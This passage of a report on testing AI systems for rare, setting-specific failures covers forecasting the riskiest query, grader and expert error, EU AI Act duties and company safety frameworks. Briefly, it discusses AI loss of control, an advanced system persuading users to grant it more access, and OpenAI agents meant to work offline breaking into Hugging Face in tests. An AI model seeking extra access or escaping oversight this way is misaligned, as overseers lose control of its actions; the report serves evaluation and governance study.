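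But Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure, and the results changed when they used a different one. They say their figures allow a controlled comparison between models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Like the other methods here, theirs gives the failure rate for a particular collection of prompts, and somebody still has to show that people write prompts like those.

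*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) raises a different objection, that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This matters most for agents that can act on real systems, and it is one reason to look for a method that can forecast severe failures without causing them.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

After release, a system may receive a million times as many queries as anyone tested, and the riskiest of them may be far worse than the riskiest one in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast how much worse. It has four steps:

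1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's reply contains the failure. This can be one in a million even if nobody has ever seen the query cause a failure.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Riskier queries have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with a higher score) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
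4. The riskiest of n queries should have about the score that one query in n exceeds. Set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and convert the score back to a probability with p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of the worst flood in a century from a shorter record. According to the theory, the highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this scale.

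In an invented example, suppose that one test query in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−6 and 10^−4. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by another third:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query | Source |
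|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, measured the risk of every query with four Claude models, and tried to forecast the highest risk in a large group from a small one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including forecasts from only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the scores instead of the highest ones.

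The forecasts' average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that an error of this size would make little practical difference, but a developer would not know that in advance.

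Most of these forecasts were also for the probability of a single harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling replies. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

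Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure each query's risk directly, then predicted the worst risk among queries they had set aside. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both the group used for the forecast and the group used to check it. This is a fair test of forecasting from a small sample to a larger one of the same kind, but an easy test of forecasting for requests on new subjects.

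### Why a forecast can't cover a setting the test left out

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Suppose two chatbots behave identically in ordinary conversations, but one fails in 0.001% of crisis conversations and the other in 50%. A test without crisis conversations would give both chatbots the same scores and therefore the same forecast, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Collecting more ordinary conversations or fitting a better curve would not help, because the chatbots differ only in crisis conversations.

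A test can miss a rare setting by chance even when the evaluator samples correctly. In the running example, a sample of 100 conversations drawn in proportion to use has a 37% chance of including nobody in crisis. The forecast would then describe only ordinary use, even though about 100 of every 10,000 real conversations would involve someone in crisis.

Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that the forecast can be much too low when use includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks. They also tried the forecast on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the result was too low by a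 factor of about 60. They had divided these messages at random, so even a sample from the right source can produce a forecast that is too low when the highest risks rise faster than the line.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in an artificial test where a language model guarded a password, and by a factor of about 14 in another where a simulated agent avoided traps. But the training uses a large collection of inputs, and would probably do little for a setting that was also missing from that collection.

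A simpler remedy is to forecast each setting separately. The developer of the invented chatbot could measure the risk in 1,000 crisis conversations and forecast the highest risk among the 10,000 it expects. The forecast could still be wrong, but the ten riskiest conversations would all come from that setting.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that every reply is graded correctly. Suppose the chatbot's crisis failure rate has fallen to 0.1% and an evaluator runs 3,000 crisis tests. About three replies will be failures. If an automated grader catches all three but also wrongly flags 1% of the good replies, it will add about 30 false alarms. The measured failure rate will then be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

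Even after subtracting the expected 30 false alarms, the evaluator could not reliably tell three real failures from none, because the number of false alarms varies by about five from one test to another by chance alone. The evaluator would also have to know the grader's error rate very precisely, because a grader that wrongly flagged 1.1% of good replies instead of 1% would produce three more false alarms.

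It is better to have people check the 33 flagged replies, which takes little time, but this will not find failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses one failure in five, a clean result from 3,000 tests gives a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and the evaluator needs 3,750 tests to get back to 0.1%. To find out how many failures the grader misses, people have to read replies that it passed, nearly all of which will be good.

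More efficient sampling makes grader errors more important. Importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the real model's replies, rightly or wrongly. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, a model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would appear to have a rate eleven times as high. Taking more samples would not remove this error. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge can make mistakes.

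Many developers never measure how well their graders agree with people. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, chosen to illustrate different problems rather than to represent the field. Of these, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrected for chance. The paper cites one comparison in which two people agreed at 0.835 on such a measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement with people was 0.567 for a language model, 0.432 for a panel of three models, and 0.049 for a program that searched for matching text.

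### When experts disagree

An evaluator can check a grader against experts only if the experts agree with each other. Caban also cites *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study in which the agreement between three psychiatrists was only 0.087 to 0.295. The researchers wrote 90 messages about mental-health problems, collected replies from four language models, and asked the psychiatrists to rate all 360 replies on eight aspects of safety and quality.

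The figures are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. At 0.295, those differences account for less than a third of the variation, and the rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. Researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable value. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same instructions. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

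Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of what a good reply should do. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. Some were also consistently stricter than others, by an average of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings hides a real disagreement about how to treat people.

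Adding raters can still make an average more stable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, the reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales, while the reliability of the average of eight to ten experts was about 0.8. A second panel would probably arrive at similar averages, but that would not show which of the psychiatrists in the other study was right.

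Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk, and their agreement was 0.77. A language model given the same instructions agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81. Jafari and colleagues used a different statistic, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

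A more likely reason is that the clinicians answered narrower questions. Their form had 30 items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. The psychiatrists scored broader qualities from 1 to 5 and saw only one reply instead of a whole conversation. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark the clinicians used, credits the narrower questions and a fixed order of decisions for the improvement in agreement.

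Two more studies fit this explanation. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored language models on several outcomes. Their agreement was 0.82 on the main one, a fairly narrow question about how far a model had recognised a user's delusion. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), automated judges gave replies an overall safety score from 1 to 5. Their agreement with human experts was poor, at 0.12 to 0.28 for safety and relevance.

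The clinicians had also practised together before the study and received feedback during it, and they all worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that created the benchmark. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. Agreement on a narrow question also doesn't show that it is the right question. Psychiatrists may all agree that a chatbot gave the number of a crisis line, but disagree about whether this was the safest reply or ended a conversation that was helping.

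Expert time also limits the size of a test. The study by Bentley and colleagues required 270 readings of conversations of up to 4,000 words. If three clinicians read each of the 3,000 crisis conversations needed for a bound of 0.1%, that would take 9,000 readings. In practice, most of the grading will be automated, and experts will check a sample.

More tests reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty due to disagreement about what counts as a failure. Suppose one psychiatrist would count 3% of the chatbot's crisis replies as failures and another would count 8%. With 3,000 tests, an evaluator could estimate either figure to within about one percentage point, but the gap would remain. Reporting both rates, and what each psychiatrist counted as a failure, would be more informative than reporting an average of 5.5%, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

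## Which settings do laws and safety frameworks single out, and who must test them?

An evaluator may know that a setting is dangerous and how many tests it needs, but have no duty to run them. Laws and company policies determine which AI systems get extra scrutiny, and they use different criteria. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems mainly by their purpose, while AI companies go by what a model can do. Apollo Research's framework starts from where a system runs and what it can reach from there. Makers of driverless cars state the conditions in which a car may drive. A setting that stands out by one of these criteria may not stand out by another, and the crisis conversations in the running example don't stand out by several of them.

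### Intended use: the EU's high-risk list

The AI Act applies most of its testing duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product-safety law covers and that an outside body must assess before sale. Many medical devices qualify this way. A system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in hiring, education, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and the triage of emergency patients.

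Whether the list covers a system depends on the use intended by its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks the draft guidelines could cover a chatbot that judges how urgently a person in a mental-health crisis needs help. The chatbot in the running example probably falls outside the list because its developer offers it as a general assistant. The legal test does not consider that crisis conversations account for 98% of its harm.

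Classifying systems by intended use lets a company work out its duties before it has any users. Once a system is on the list, its setting strongly affects what the provider must do. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to look for risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Under Article 10, the test data must suit the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the provider intends people to use the system. The provider must also report accuracy for particular groups of people.

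None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for systems covered by product law start on 2 August 2028.

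Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of an Annex III system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### Why no single accuracy threshold fits

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) examines what this leaves open, using the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. The paper begins with an app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that software that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

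An invented detector shows how much depends on the setting. Suppose it finds 95% of melanomas and wrongly flags 10% of harmless moles, and that each person has one mole examined:

| | General population | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Melanomas | 200 | 200 |
| Melanomas found | 190 | 190 |
| False alarms | 9,980 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who have melanoma | 1.9% | 70% |
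| Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no melanoma" | 99.8% | 80% |

This detector would fail a rule requiring 95% accuracy in both places, but software that never finds a cancer would pass that rule in the general population. If a rule instead required at least half of the flagged people to have melanoma, the detector would pass in the clinic and fail in the general population, although its error rates are the same in both.

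In the general population, the detector produces about 53 false alarms for each melanoma it finds. In the clinic, it produces fewer than one false alarm for every two melanomas it finds. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to re-examine a healthy person. A developer can express this by giving one kind of error more weight, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service is ethically contested.

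The threshold also depends on whether the software replaces existing care or adds to it. The software would have to do better than dermatologists if a hospital used it in place of their yearly check-ups, but a lower standard might be enough if family doctors used it as an extra check. Even the comparison with dermatologists is unclear, since the provider could choose an average one or the best one.

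The researchers conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all the uses the Act covers. Their argument is conceptual and leaves aside medical-device law, which may add its own requirements. Under their argument, a regulator could still set a minimum for one well-defined use, such as the share of melanomas that a detector must find in specialist clinics. But they don't expect the European standard now being drafted to set such minimums. They think it will mostly prescribe how to choose and document accuracy measures, so each provider will have to set and defend its own pass mark. In most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance.

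### Capability: the Code of Practice and company frameworks

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines by their high-impact capabilities. It presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and benchmark results can also count as evidence.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre have warned against trusting such results too much. Their paper, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviews about 110 studies of flaws in benchmarks. A common complaint is that developers run a test once, on the model alone, and so learn little about how the model behaves with people and other software. The review also cites a finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other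 domains.

Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. The Omnibus clarifies that following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, though developers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

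The Code addresses settings only indirectly. Developers are to test a model with tools and surrounding software like those it will have in expected use, and to assess it during development and after release. The assessment is organised around the four risks rather than the places where people use the model, so a developer could do all this conscientiously and still not know how often the model fails in hospitals.

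The largest AI companies also have their own frameworks, built on capability thresholds. Stix and colleagues quote two thresholds from 2025 that concern AI research. Anthropic's was a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and Google DeepMind's was a model whose use had substantially sped up AI progress. Both refer to work inside an AI company as a measure of what the model can do, not of how often it fails there.

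The frameworks differ in what they require for internal use:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development too.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, extends the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research.
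- Anthropic replaced the policy with the threshold above in February 2026. The new version relies on published risk reports and a safety roadmap, and is less strict about pausing development.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. According to Stix and colleagues, the law also counts loss of control among the critical incidents that developers must report.

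Thresholds of this kind can cover settings that have no customers, such as the hacking tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They are much less useful for the crisis setting, because a chatbot that overlooks a threat of suicide has too little ability rather than too much. It could stay below every threshold and still do most of its harm in 1% of its conversations.

### Setting, access and authority: Apollo's framework

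Stix and colleagues avoid capability thresholds because researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Their framework looks at three things outside the model that an owner can inspect and change today: the deployment context, or setting; "affordances", the resources a system can reach, such as email or the internet; and "permissions", what it is authorised to do with those resources. An agent might be able to open a social media site but not be permitted to post there.

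Each part comes with questions, applied here to an invented triage tool:

| | Questions | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Would a malfunction do severe harm? Could it spread through connected systems? | Could a wrong ranking also disrupt bed planning or ambulances? |
| Affordances | Does the task need this access? What else could the system do with it? | Does the tool have to change patient records, or only read them? |
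| Permissions | Is this the least authority that will do the job? Is the loss of human oversight worth it? | May the tool reorder the queue before a nurse has looked? |

An evaluator should also ask whether a more advanced system could persuade its users to give it more access or authority. A few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be refused regardless of the benefits.

In this framework, a context is high-stakes if people can reasonably expect a malfunction there to have severe effects, and if complexity or lack of time makes one failure likely to set off others. Stix and colleagues propose critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes contexts. Countries define critical infrastructure differently. EU cybersecurity law includes health, so a hospital would probably count.

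The evidence behind this list is thin. The researchers collected descriptions of how people might lose control of AI, and found two detailed scenarios set in critical infrastructure and two in the military. They added AI research because it was getting more attention from companies and researchers, and because AI that speeds up its own development might become dangerous quickly. The scenario counts reflect what people have imagined, and the report doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is.

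The risk of a disaster that hasn't happened may have to be judged by argument alone, and the Hugging Face break-in has since made AI companies' internal work look like a reasonable setting to single out. The break-in also showed why checking access is difficult. OpenAI had meant its agents to work without the internet, so a list of the affordances it had granted would have been wrong. The framework would also miss the crisis setting, because a chatbot that only writes replies has almost no access or authority but can still harm the person reading them.

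### Operating conditions: what driverless cars have and chatbots lack

Engineers of driverless cars write down the conditions in which a system is designed to work, called its operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering society, defines the term in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation. The conditions can include weather, place, time of day and type of road. For a shuttle bus, the domain might be mapped streets in one town, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight, no snow, and no more than 5 mm of rain an hour.

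Engineers use this list to decide what to test. They try the shuttle in simulation, on a closed track and then on the road, concentrating on the limits and on difficult combinations of conditions, such as a cyclist crossing in heavy rain just before dusk. They can't test every combination, since five conditions with four levels each make 1,024. They also test whether the shuttle detects that it is about to leave its domain. If the rain gets too heavy, it has to stop somewhere safe or hand over to a driver.

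A company can also use a domain to exclude a dangerous setting, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways with construction zones. But a domain doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested everything inside it. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses on streets inside its domain.

General-purpose assistants have nothing comparable, mainly because there is no agreed list of what makes a conversation easy or hard. A shuttle can measure rain with a sensor, but a chatbot has to recognise a crisis from the user's words, and it can't hand over a conversation it has misread.

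Companies also have a commercial reason to release general assistants with few limits on where they can be used, since people buy them for their breadth. J3016 similarly reserves its highest level, 5, for a car that can drive anywhere a person could. Usage policies for assistants forbid some uses, but they don't specify which of the permitted uses the test results hold for.

A narrower product can have a domain. The triage tool's domain might be adult patients, with a nurse typing the notes in Dutch and entering the pulse and blood pressure. The software could refuse to rank a patient who was 15 or whose pulse had not been entered. Checking whether the nurse's notes were accurate would be harder. The AI Act takes a step towards this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to write instructions that state the intended purpose and the known circumstances in which use may be dangerous.

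### A triage tool and three organisations

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software company (the integrator) builds it into a triage tool, and a hospital buys the tool. The tool reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently each emergency patient needs a doctor.

The tool would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes the draft as stating that emergency triage systems "may qualify", and Osborne Clarke reports that the draft gives software for prioritising emergency patients as an example. The draft excludes software that only manages appointments.

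If the tool is also a medical device, the Omnibus requires it to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, with the AI Act's requirements added. The amended Act gives no separate starting date for a tool that is high-risk by both routes, so a cautious integrator would plan for December 2027. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, which could reduce the integrator's duties under the AI Act.

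| | Developer | Integrator | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Document the model; if it has systemic risk, evaluate and reduce that risk | Manage risks, test the tool and show that it is accurate enough | Follow the instructions and monitor the tool in use |
| Duties under the AI Act begin | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Tests it can run | Medical questions, dangerous capabilities, replay of its own users' conversations | Old triage records, trials in partner hospitals | A trial in which nurses don't see the suggestions, then observation of nurses who do |
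| What it may not know | The integrator's instructions to the model, the patients, what nurses do with a suggestion | How the developer trained the model, its known failures, the patients at each new hospital | How the model works, what the others tested, failures at other hospitals |

Before first using a tool on the Annex III list, a public hospital must also assess how the tool could affect people's rights. The integrator can ask hospitals to help test the tool before it goes on sale, because the Act allows trials in real conditions under a testing plan. Such a trial could show whether tired nurses accept wrong suggestions, which neither the developer nor a test on old records would detect.

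The integrator's biggest problem is getting information from the developer. Developers already have to describe their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. Under Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system will also have to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give. Authorities will be able to fine companies that break this rule, but the rule takes effect only when the other high-risk duties do, and the companies settle the details in their contract.

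Under Article 25, an integrator that turns a finished general assistant into a triage tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's developer must share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The developer is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the integrator with full responsibility and much less of the information and access it needs to test the tool, although an integrator that reads the terms first could choose a different supplier.

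Even if all three organisations did their duty, some failures could go untested. The developer might update the model after the integrator had finished its tests, and an update that changed little for most users could matter a lot for triage. The Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so the integrator would need to know about the update and run the tests again.

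Other failures appear only in the queue. If the tool rates too many patients with minor injuries as urgent, a man with chest pain may get the right rating and still wait longer because those patients are ahead of him. An accuracy test that compares each rating with the correct one would count his case as a success.

A single hospital may take years to see enough patients from a rare group to test a system on them. Suppose the hospital sees 60,000 emergency patients a year and 1% of them, or 600, speak through an interpreter. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 of these cases without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would take six months. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000, which would take five years. Twenty such hospitals together would have enough cases in three months, provided doctors had judged how urgent each one really was.

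The hospitals may not know of one another, and the developer may never see the patients' records, so the integrator is the natural party to combine the results. The Act will require the integrator to have a plan for monitoring the tool after sale, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027. If the template included a breakdown of failures by type of patient and hospital, the integrator could find a problem that no single hospital had enough cases to detect.

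## How should results from different settings be combined into a decision?

A new version of a model may do better in one setting and worse in another, so a developer who tests each setting separately also needs a rule for weighing the results to decide whether to release it. The developer should choose that rule before seeing the results. The chatbot in the running example is a hard case because its new version fails less often in ordinary use but more often with people in crisis.

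### Four rules applied to two models

The average failure rate is the sum of exposure share × failure rate over all settings, so every failure counts equally. Severity-weighted harm, the expected harm per use from the harm formula, also multiplies each setting's term by that setting's severity.

The worst-setting rule ignores exposure shares and judges a model by the setting where the average conversation does most harm:

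worst-setting score = the highest value, in any setting, of (failure rate × severity)

A developer can also set a separate ceiling for each setting and allow a model to operate only where it meets the limit:

failure rate in the setting ≤ ceiling for the setting

Suppose the ceilings are 0.2% for ordinary use and 1% for people in crisis.

| Rule | Old model | New model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
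| Average failure rate | 0.149% | 0.12% | New model preferred |
| Severity-weighted harm per conversation | 0.051 | 0.070 | Old model preferred |
| Worst-setting score | 5 | 7 | Old model preferred |
| Ceiling of 0.2% in ordinary use | 0.1% | 0.05% | Both pass |
| Ceiling of 1% with people in crisis | 5% | 7% | Both fail |

Only the ceilings can rule out both models. The other rules only rank them, and the better model may still be too dangerous to use. In practice, an evaluator would compare each ceiling with an upper bound on the failure rate rather than the measured rate, which may be low by chance.

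The 1% ceiling is not very strict. A chatbot that just met it would fail in 100 of 10,000 crisis conversations. At a severity of 100, those failures would do about ten times as much harm as all the old model's ordinary failures.

### The worst share of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is a compromise between averaging over everything and looking only at the worst setting. It is the mean loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. The evaluator chooses the share, and can apply it either to single conversations or to the average harm in each setting. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains that these are different measures, and they diverge in the running example:

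| Worst share counted | Single conversations, old model | Single conversations, new model | Setting averages, old model | Setting averages, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 5.1 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.1% | 50.5 | 70.3 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

CVaR computed on setting averages moves from severity-weighted harm in the top row to the worst-setting score once the share falls to 1%. If it is computed on single conversations instead, a very small share can't distinguish the models, because the worst 0.01% of conversations are all crisis failures for both. A large share adds little information beyond average harm. Fewer than 1% of conversations fail, so the worst 1% contains every failure, and CVaR is the average harm multiplied by 100.

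CVaR and severity-weighted harm can rank two models differently. If a crisis failure were only twice as bad as an ordinary one, the new model would do slightly less total harm, 1,895 units against 1,990. But the old model would still do better on CVaR, which here covers the worst 10% of use, measured by setting averages.

The version based on single conversations has the great advantage of needing no labels. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) cites an interpretation of CVaR as the worst mean loss for any subgroup of a given size. In the running example, the old model's figure of 5.1 for the worst 1% means that no group with at least 1% of the conversations has an average harm above 5.1, including groups nobody has thought of. The guarantee covers only the kinds of conversation in the test, and the evaluator still has to judge how bad each failure is.

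*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with three AI judges scoring the answers for harm. It proposes admitting only models whose CVaR for the worst 5% of prompts is below a chosen limit. It also argues that averages hide large differences in the worst cases, but its main results give this limited support, because ranking the models by mean or by CVaR produces the same order except for one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were close on both measures. The worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, and the researchers say they could not separate some models with similar scores.

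*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) found no universally accepted procedure for choosing the share in any of the fields that use CVaR. A developer could report results for several shares, as in the table above, so that readers can see whether the preferred model depends on the share.

### Do people have to agree on severity?

Severity weights are value judgements, and people may reasonably disagree about how many wrong dates are as bad as one missed threat of suicide. But they don't need to agree on a number if every plausible number leads to the same decision. For the two chatbots, the models do equal harm at this severity:

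break-even severity = (ordinary share × fall in ordinary failure rate) ÷ (crisis share × rise in crisis failure rate)

= (0.99 × 0.0005) ÷ (0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 2.5

The old model does less harm if the severity is above the break-even value, so a person who puts the severity at 5 and one who puts it at 1,000 can make the same choice.

The exposure share may matter more. The old model does less harm if crisis conversations make up more than about 0.025% of use at a severity of 100, or more than about 0.4% at a severity of 6. If the real share were 0.05%, the two severities would lead to opposite conclusions, and the developer would have to make a value judgement and defend it.

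The calculation also assumes that the rise from 5% to 7% is not due to chance. With 500 crisis tests of each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a measured rise of 2 points. With 3,000 tests of each, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Evaluators don't need to weight the settings if a new model is at least as good as the old one in every setting. OpenAI claims this type of improvement, known as a Pareto improvement, for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. It says Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The claim covers two kinds of request rather than every setting.

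An overall result can hide a decline in one area. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one Anthropic model with different safeguards. The system card, the safety document published with the model, reports that it generally performed like earlier models on safeguards and user wellbeing, but that some of its responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse.

### Why the worst setting often looks worse than it is

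As an evaluator tests more settings, the highest measured failure rate tends to rise by chance alone. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of 1% in each of 50 settings, and the evaluator runs 100 tests in each. There is a 60% chance that the highest measured rate will be 4% or more, so a rule that rejected any system with a measured rate above 3% in any setting would reject this one more often than not.

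Similar noise affects a public dashboard on AI safety that Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built from 19 benchmarks and describe in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They changed each test item in several ways, for example by rewording it or placing it in a simulated job for an AI agent. They then scored 18 models both by their average over these versions and by their worst answer to each item. The worst-answer scores were 14 to 37 points lower, and some models changed rank.

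Part of that fall would occur even if the changes in wording made no difference. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each version safely, its average score would be 80. But all five answers would be safe only 33% of the time, so its worst-answer score would be 33. Real answers to versions of the same question are not independent, which makes the effect smaller. An evaluator would still have to repeat each version several times to learn how much of the fall came from the wording.

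The simplest remedy for noise is to test the worst-looking settings again with new conversations. If the setting that had scored 4% had a true rate of 1%, a test of 1,000 new conversations would almost certainly produce a result below 2%. The evaluator should use only the new results for the decision, because including the original 100 conversations would keep some of the bad luck that drew attention to the setting.

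When new data are hard to get, statistical methods can combine information from several groups. *SureMap* (2024) notes that separate averages can be poor estimates for groups with few samples. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that regression gave considerably more accurate results, even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Such methods depend on similarities between groups, so they could make an unusual and dangerous setting look ordinary.

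Evaluators often deal with small groups by leaving them out or merging them. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for machine-learning models, tripled the size of one test set of online comments to better measure the worst group's accuracy. It also left out the group for psychiatric or mental illness, which had too little data for an accurate estimate. Accuracy for that group had seemed higher than for the others, so leaving it out probably didn't change the worst-group score. But an evaluator who drops a group for lack of data should list it as untested.

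### When a ceiling blocks a useful system

Enforcing a separate risk limit in every setting can make a system less useful. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) examined three small language models that could decline to answer multiple-choice questions. A limit on the overall error rate was easier to meet, but it could be met even when some groups of questions had too many errors, and it failed in up to 47% of trials after a mild change in the mix of groups. Enforcing the limit for every group gave better protection, but in the two main comparisons the share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower.

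Whether such harm is worth accepting depends on what people would do without the system. Suppose the old chatbot holds 10,000 crisis conversations and fails in 500 of them, doing 50,000 units of harm. If nobody else would have answered, the 9,500 good conversations may have prevented harm. They would outweigh the failures if they prevented more than about 5.3 units each on average. For the new model, the threshold is about 7.5 units.

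This calculation assumes that severity measures how much worse off people are than they would have been with no chatbot. By that standard, missing a hint of suicide would be less severe than encouraging suicide, because a person whose hint is missed may be no worse off than if they had talked to nobody. An evaluator should count the two kinds of failure separately.

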